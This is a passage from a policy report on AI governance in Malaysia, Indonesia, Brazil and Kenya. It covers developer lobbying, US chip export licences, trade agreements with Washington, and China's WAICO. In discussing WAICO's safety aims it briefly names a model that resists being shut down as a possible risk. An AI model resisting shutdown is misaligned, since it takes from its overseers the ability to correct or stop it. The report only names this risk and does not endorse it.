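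The compliance condition explains why the results so far are modest and how to get better ones. Retraining a frontier model or delaying its release could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, which is more than Brazil alone could plausibly threaten. It would cost almost nothing to send Brazil the safety documents that the developer already prepares for California and the EU, or to tell Kenya about a serious incident on the same day as officials in California. Even a weak threat might be enough to get a developer to do these things.

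Governments can make test results a condition of public purchases. A developer would lose less from this than from having its product blocked, but it has little reason to doubt the threat, because ministries often decline to buy products. If several health ministries used the same list of questions, they could make this threat jointly without a treaty.

The Grok case also suggests that the public is more likely to support demands that address visible harms. People could see the harm on their screens and understood it at once. A government that blocked a popular chatbot because its developer had not tested whether it could help someone misuse pathogens would have to explain a danger that nobody had seen, while users complained. The government is therefore probably less likely to carry out a threat to block it, unless an accident has already happened somewhere.

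### Pressure from the companies

Companies can also withhold products. After the ANPD's order in July 2024, Meta paused the launch of its AI assistant in Brazil. Meta may have been exercising ordinary caution, since it could not be sure what the authority would allow. The pause also showed Brazilians that regulation could leave them without a product that people elsewhere were already using.

A state can lose access to a model even when neither it nor the developer chooses to end that access. In June 2026 the American government ordered a halt to foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic disabled them, according to *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (Dey, Dastin and Thomas, 2026). The order covered foreign governments, companies and individuals. A ministry that fears losing a model will hesitate to threaten to block it, and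 threatening to block a model that is already unavailable gives the ministry no leverage.

Jobs and investment give developers a less visible form of influence. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government, eager for outsourcing work, has in effect sided with Meta against the people suing it. The plaintiffs come from several African countries, while the government wants jobs for Kenyans, so officials are pursuing their own goals, not simply giving in to a foreign company. Their choice still makes Kenya less likely to act against a developer that has promised to hire there. Johor's government faces a similar choice each time it considers imposing conditions on a data centre.

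A developer can comply with a government's demand, refuse it, or lobby to change it. If a rule would cost $100 million a year and a $5 million campaign had a 10% chance of removing it, the expected saving in the first year would be $10 million, twice the cost of the campaign. The largest developers have the most to gain from lobbying and can spread its cost over many countries. A legislator in Jakarta or Brasília may see the same arguments, sometimes in the same words, that companies have already used in Brussels.

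*Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) reports that American technology companies were putting pressure on Indonesia's government in June 2026, just as the communications ministry sent its drafts on AI ethics and the national roadmap to the State Secretariat, which prepares regulations for the president. The drafts set out broad principles and also aim to attract investment in skills and infrastructure, so the ministry was writing rules for some of the companies whose money it wanted. The drafts apparently had no rules for frontier models, so there was little on catastrophic risk for the companies to remove. They could still influence whether later rules from the energy or health ministries cover frontier models.

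Brazil has seen more open campaigns. In May 2023, shortly before the Chamber of Deputies was due to vote on a bill to regulate online platforms, Google used its Brazilian home page to warn users that the bill could make their internet worse. Few lobbyists can reach most of a country's internet users at once, as Google could. The government ordered Google to label the message as advertising or face a fine of a million reais an hour, and Google took it down. The Chamber postponed the vote the same day, and the bill has not advanced since, though deputies had other reasons to hesitate, including opposition from conservative parties.

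The platforms won the change they wanted on social media algorithms in the AI bill, but the Senate kept the duties on general-purpose models and the payments to authors. Musicians and publishers will defend those payments in the Chamber. No comparable group backs the clauses on testing and incident reports, so those clauses may be easier to weaken when deputies rewrite the bill.

Some of what companies tell legislators is useful. Kenya's AI bill would have required start-ups to keep records of training data that they cannot obtain, and a developer could have pointed this out before publication. Legislators can use such advice and still limit its influence by publishing every submission they receive. A Brazilian legislator could then see whether a company that calls incident reporting unworkable in Brazil already does it in California.

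## How far do Washington and Beijing limit their choices?

The United States limits what these countries can buy much more than it limits which AI laws they can pass. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips to most buyers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. China relies mostly on offers of training, technology and membership of WAICO, whose founding treaty was apparently not yet in force in early December. All four countries have ties with both powers, but it is unclear whether that gives them more freedom or two sets of demands to satisfy.

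### Chip controls since 2025

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to ration AI chips for most of the world. It let 18 close allies buy freely and barred countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya were among roughly 120 countries in between. By default, each could have imported about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, not counting orders of fewer than about 1,700. Exporters would also have needed a licence to send these countries the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used for frontier models.

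None of this took effect. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. For the next 18 months, most buyers in the four countries could get chips without a licence, but Chinese-owned ones could not. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, confirmed that the restriction applied to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in any country. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), weak enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy chips abroad in the meantime, though administration officials disputed that there had been a gap.

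The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came in November. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning the chips might end up with Chinese users. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The commerce secretary can add more countries.

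A second part of the rule applies worldwide. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that rents out significant amounts of computing to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social networks.

| Period | Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | National caps on chips | The same |
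| May 2025 to November 2026 | Licences for Chinese-owned buyers | The same |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Licences for all buyers except American-owned ones | Licences for Chinese-owned buyers and for data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The rule could still change, because it took effect as an "interim final rule" and the public can comment on it until mid-January 2027. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who suggested that the bureau had not written the rule itself. If so, companies may find problems in it that the bureau's specialists would have caught.

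### What the licences mean for plans at home

Under the exemption for American companies, Microsoft can fill a data centre in Malaysia with new chips as long as the exporter reports the sale, but a Malaysian company has to wait for a licence that Washington may refuse. This favours American ownership of computing in Malaysia, although the Malaysian government wants a "sovereign AI cloud" so that it depends less on foreigners. Brazil's planned supercomputer could face the same difficulty.

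Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres that rent computing to other companies face the most scrutiny. Suppose a Malaysian-owned centre in Johor earns 60% of its revenue from American customers and 40% from Chinese ones. Until November, it could serve both with the chips it had managed to buy. To expand, it must now drop its Chinese customers, serve them with slower Chinese chips, or persuade American officials to license its chip purchases despite those customers. Malaysia could once let the company decide whom to serve, but Washington now has a say in that decision.

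The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries that need licences to show a foreign factory or packaging company that their advanced designs are harmless. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as narrowing the options for factories and for companies that assemble and test chips. Malaysia does a lot of assembly and testing, and hopes to design its own chips.

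None of this stops Malaysia from requiring safety tests or incident reports, but it could make testing more expensive. A safety institute that wanted to run the largest open-weight models itself would need licensed chips or an American cloud provider. A small test team could probably manage with rented machines.

The rule might even help Malaysia in one way, because data centres must now investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. Malaysia could require data centres to give its own regulator a copy of the findings. At the moment the information serves American security policy, and no Malaysian official is known to have asked for it.

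### Malaysia's attempt to stay on good terms

Malaysia had itself tried to deal with chip diversion. On 14 July 2025, soon after reports that Washington was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, its trade ministry began requiring permits to export, tranship or transit advanced AI chips of American origin. Companies have to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The ministry relied on the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, so it needed no new law.

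The permit covers chips leaving Malaysia. It does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips over the internet while they stay in Johor, the practice the United States targeted in November 2026. Malaysia's cooperation may have delayed the American licences, but it did not prevent them. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, so Malaysia now has to enforce an American policy reasonably well to avoid them.

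In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, with a model from DeepSeek. Within about a day the deputy minister's office had withdrawn the remarks, and the trade ministry said that the project was private and that the government had not endorsed it. American officials had just warned companies about the legal risks of using Huawei's AI chips. The announcement may simply have been wrong, but Malaysia's haste to disown it suggests that the government was worried about Washington's reaction.

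### The trade agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia

Trade agreements can restrict a country's laws more directly. Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States on 26 October 2025, the same day that ASEAN's leaders adopted the AI SAFE declaration. Indonesia signed a similar one on 19 February 2026. In return for lower American tariffs, both countries promised not to discriminate against American digital companies and to let data move to the United States.

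A ban on discrimination still allows many kinds of AI law. Malaysia could require every chatbot company to protect children, whether it came from California, Hangzhou or Kuala Lumpur. Duties on frontier developers are more open to challenge, because most frontier developers are American. If Malaysia copied California's revenue threshold of $500 million, nearly all the companies above it would be American or Chinese, and an American one might complain that the law discriminated in practice. Malaysia could reasonably answer that it took the threshold from an American state.

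Malaysia also promised not to make American companies hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. This clause is the most likely to cause trouble for its planned safety institute. Testing a model by sending it questions requires no source code, but a developer could argue that its unpublished test results are proprietary knowledge and that Malaysia cannot demand them before a launch. The agreement does not explicitly settle that question, and Malaysia might avoid the dispute if it is worried about its tariff rate.

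Other clauses concern Malaysia's dealings with third countries. Malaysia agreed to cooperate on export controls and to consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". If it signed a trade agreement that Washington considered a threat to such interests, the United States could cancel its own deal with Malaysia and bring back higher tariffs. Within weeks, in November 2025, China's commerce ministry told Malaysia that it had "grave concerns" about parts of the agreement, and Malaysia had to explain its commitments to Beijing.

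Both agreements have been signed, but their clauses are not binding until the governments notify each other that they have finished their domestic procedures. They had not done so by 20 February 2026, one day after Indonesia signed, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling removed much of what the two countries stood to gain in return for their concessions, although Washington has other tariff laws it can use. It is uncertain whether the governments have since completed these steps.

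So far, Malaysia and Indonesia have both acted as if they can still regulate American companies. Malaysia blocked Grok less than three months after signing its agreement, and Indonesia blocked it while its own agreement was nearly ready. Sexual images of children are an easy case, however, because no American official wanted to be seen defending them. We would learn more about how far the agreements limit the two countries if either demanded unpublished safety tests from an American company.

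### The investigation of Brazil

Brazil has no comparable agreement, and Washington has pressured it more openly. In July 2025 President Donald Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and court orders against American social networks. Days later the US Trade Representative opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that the Trade Representative finds unreasonable or discriminatory. The Supreme Court ruling concerned a different law, so it did not end the investigation.

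The investigation covers subjects as different as ethanol and deforestation. Its digital part concerns court orders to remove political posts, the liability of platforms for what users write, limits on sending personal data abroad, and government support for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. It was not opened over rules for frontier models, but its complaint that Brazil's rules impose costs on American technology companies could easily extend to an AI law.

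The law normally gives the trade representative a year to reach a decision, which put the deadline in July 2026. Brazil kept regulating American companies during the investigation, at least where children and sexual images were concerned, and for AI policy that is more informative than the penalty. In September 2025 it enacted a law to protect children on digital platforms, and in January 2026 its authorities demanded that X restrict Grok.

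It is harder to tell whether Washington has affected the AI bill. The Chamber of Deputies has delayed the bill throughout the dispute, but it was already moving slowly before July 2025, and the Chamber's president attributed the delay to the lack of an agreement with the Senate. Showing that Washington stopped the bill would require evidence that deputies changed or postponed particular clauses because of the tariffs, and no such evidence is public so far.

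### What WAICO's agreement provides for

China's main offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Prime Minister Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and said that every nation needs a seat at the table.

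Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, gives the fullest account of the agreement. WAICO will have only two organs, a Council of all members and a Secretariat. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

The voting rules give China no veto. If WAICO has 38 members, as China now says, and all of them vote, 13 can block a decision. The list of members includes 13 African countries, among them Kenya, so they could stop a proposal by voting together. In ASEAN, a single government can block a decision. China also has influence outside formal votes, because it started the organization, hosts it and will presumably pay a large share of its costs.

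Members' clearest duty is to pay annual contributions, which the Council will set using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for post. Poorer countries pay less under these classes, and the Council can also take account of a country's level of development. Members that want to leave must give at least a year's notice and settle what they owe. WAICO may also accept money from companies if the Council approves and the money does not distort its work. These companies could include AI developers, even though WAICO discusses rules for them.

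The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. Its functions include building skills, coordinating national strategies and technical standards, supporting open-source AI and matching AI supply with demand. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists capacity-building first among WAICO's priorities, then matching supply with demand, then supporting the UN's work on AI. Since China is by far the strongest AI producer among the members, much of the supply would probably be Chinese.

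Safety is one of WAICO's four purposes. According to Magliveras, members are to address AI's risks together and promote AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy". That wording could cover anything from an unreliable chatbot to a model that resists being shut down. On the five tests, WAICO's stated purposes and functions do not name loss of control or mass-casualty misuse. They place no duties on developers, create no testing body and require no incident reports. The Council can set up working groups, so a member could propose one on any of these subjects.

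Xi went slightly further in his speech opening the Shanghai conference, promising that China would keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", as reported in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The promise concerned China's own policies. The firmest offer to other countries was 5,000 training places over five years, or 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. These places are useful, but there are too few to give every ministry a team of model testers.

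### Who has joined, and who has ratified

All four countries appear on SESEC's August 2026 list of 37 members. Two documents from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs support that total. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports 29 signatories on 16 July, and *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more on 30 and 31 July. SESEC marks the same eight as latecomers.

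The ministry's account of the ceremony names only a few signatories, including Indonesia but not the other three countries. The Asset's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* lists Malaysia, Magliveras lists Kenya and Brazil, and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Brazil. There is no good reason to doubt that all four signed on the first day.

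The agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization enters into force only after three ratifications. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to the official text in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that there were 38 founding members, as reported in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). One more country had evidently joined since July. No second ratification had been reported by early December 2026.

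Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya are founding signatories of an organization that does not legally exist yet, and as far as is publicly known, none of them has ratified. Two more ratifications would bring it into existence. With only three members, two would form a quorum and both would have to agree, so the first countries to ratify after China could have unusual influence over the rules of procedure and the budget that later members would inherit.

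Indonesia seems to have decided quickly to sign. ANTARA reports that President Prabowo Subianto gave the instruction at a cabinet meeting on 13 July, three days before the ceremony. Airlangga Hartarto, the minister who signed, said that Indonesia had to be directly involved in global AI governance and wanted to help close the gap in access to AI. This is the usual argument for joining, and it is easy to act on when membership brings few duties.

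### Hedging as an explanation

These four governments join what Washington and Beijing each offer and avoid commitments to one that would rule out the other. They have mostly not followed the power they depend on most, as a rule-taker would be expected to, or put forward their own proposals, as a norm entrepreneur would. Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a Malaysian political scientist, describes such hedging as a kind of insurance for a state that can't predict how the great powers will behave.

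Brazil has quite methodically built AI ties with Chinese, American and international partners. In May 2025 it signed an AI memorandum with China that covers infrastructure and training, among other things (Brasil de Fato, *China-Brazil AI agreement reinforces joint researches and infrastructure development*, 2025). In November its ministry for public services signed a declaration with California on AI and digital technology in government (Government of California, *Declaration of Intentions*, 2025). In April 2026 Brazil made an agreement with the Chinese company iFlytek that is supposed to transfer knowledge to Brazil (Forum Macao, *Brazil and China Strengthen AI Co-operation to Support State Capacity*, 2026). In May it hosted the annual workshop of the Global Partnership on AI, a group linked to the OECD (LNCC, *Rio de Janeiro Hosted the GPAI Innovation Workshop 2026*, 2026), and in July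 it signed WAICO's agreement.

Malaysia has done much the same. It belongs to the group of countries that support the G7's Hiroshima Process, according to Twentytwo13's *Cooperation with other nations, international bodies allows Malaysia to be involved* (2025). It also has an AI memorandum with China, and a Malaysian company is setting up a joint AI centre with a Chinese state-owned one, TechNode Global reports. Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes that first met in San Francisco and has signed up to WAICO, the organization in Shanghai. India, by contrast, stayed out of WAICO and belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group on semiconductors.

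The word "hedging" can make this sound more deliberate than it was. Brazil's agreements involve different ministries, each of which may simply have wanted what was on offer. A strategy would look the same from outside as a set of unrelated agreements, at least until Washington and Beijing made conflicting demands.

### Whether it buys room to act

The case for having a second supplier is that it limits what the first can demand. Suppose a health ministry gains $100 million a year, after fees, from an American AI provider's services and could gain $80 million from a Chinese provider's. If the American provider imposes conditions that cost the ministry more than $20 million a year, the ministry should switch. Without the alternative, it might accept conditions that cost up to $100 million a year.

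An alternative can be worth having even if a ministry never uses it. When the American government halted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, a ministry that already ran a Chinese open-weight model could keep working. Offers from other countries, such as Japan and Australia, also let a state learn how different governments test models.

Critics can reply that each tie brings obligations and that these accumulate. Malaysia has a permit system for American chips but still faces American licence requirements, and it has had to answer Chinese complaints about its trade agreement with the United States. If that agreement takes effect, Malaysia would have to consult Washington about some of its digital agreements. It has also agreed to coordinate technical standards in WAICO. SESEC considers it unclear whether WAICO will lead to genuine pluralism or to the adoption of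 Chinese-led standards.

The November chip rule makes hedging harder where it had been easiest. Malaysian data centres used to serve Chinese customers with American chips and earned money from both sides. If Washington refuses licences to centres that do this, the Chinese alternative in the example above no longer protects the ministry, because using it would mean losing the American supply.

Trying to offend neither side also hampers the governance of catastrophic risk in particular, because it gives a government a reason to avoid rules on frontier developers, almost all of which are American or Chinese. It can regulate local banks and hospitals without drawing diplomatic complaints. This may help explain why all four have signed many texts on AI but proposed little about the most capable models, although a shortage of specialists also explains it.

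A duty on frontier developers could suit a state hedging between Washington and Beijing well, provided it applied equally to all of them. If Brazil asked OpenAI and DeepSeek for results from the same tests, it would not be taking sides. Both governments might dislike the request, but neither could say that Brazil had singled out its companies.

### Conduct that would tell the two apart

Both readings predict that states will join more organizations, so their doing so would not show which reading is right. The test is how a state behaves when an action would lose it the goodwill of Washington or Beijing. The table gives some cases that could arise fairly soon.

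| Situation | If hedging buys room | If both sides bind the state |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia finishes its AI bill | It asks American and Chinese developers for the same safety information | It drops the demand after one side objects, or exempts that side's companies |
| The United States considers chip licences | Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil obtains better terms, and keeps its Chinese partners | It gives up Chinese partners and still waits for licences |
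| WAICO's Council starts work | Members propose testing or incident reports, and sometimes outvote China | Members approve Chinese drafts with few changes |
| A ministry dislikes a supplier's conditions | It moves a service to another supplier | It accepts the conditions because moving is too expensive or too risky |

Private deals would make it harder to tell whether foreign pressure changed a policy. A ministry might drop a clause because its own lawyers thought it unworkable, even if an embassy complained about it the same day. Drafts, consultation responses and meeting dates would help to show why the clause was dropped, and a parliament can ask for all of these.

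So far, Washington and Beijing seem to have limited middle-income countries' choices about chips more than their choices about laws. But neither Malaysia nor Brazil has yet demanded safety information about a frontier model, so how Washington or Beijing would react is untested.
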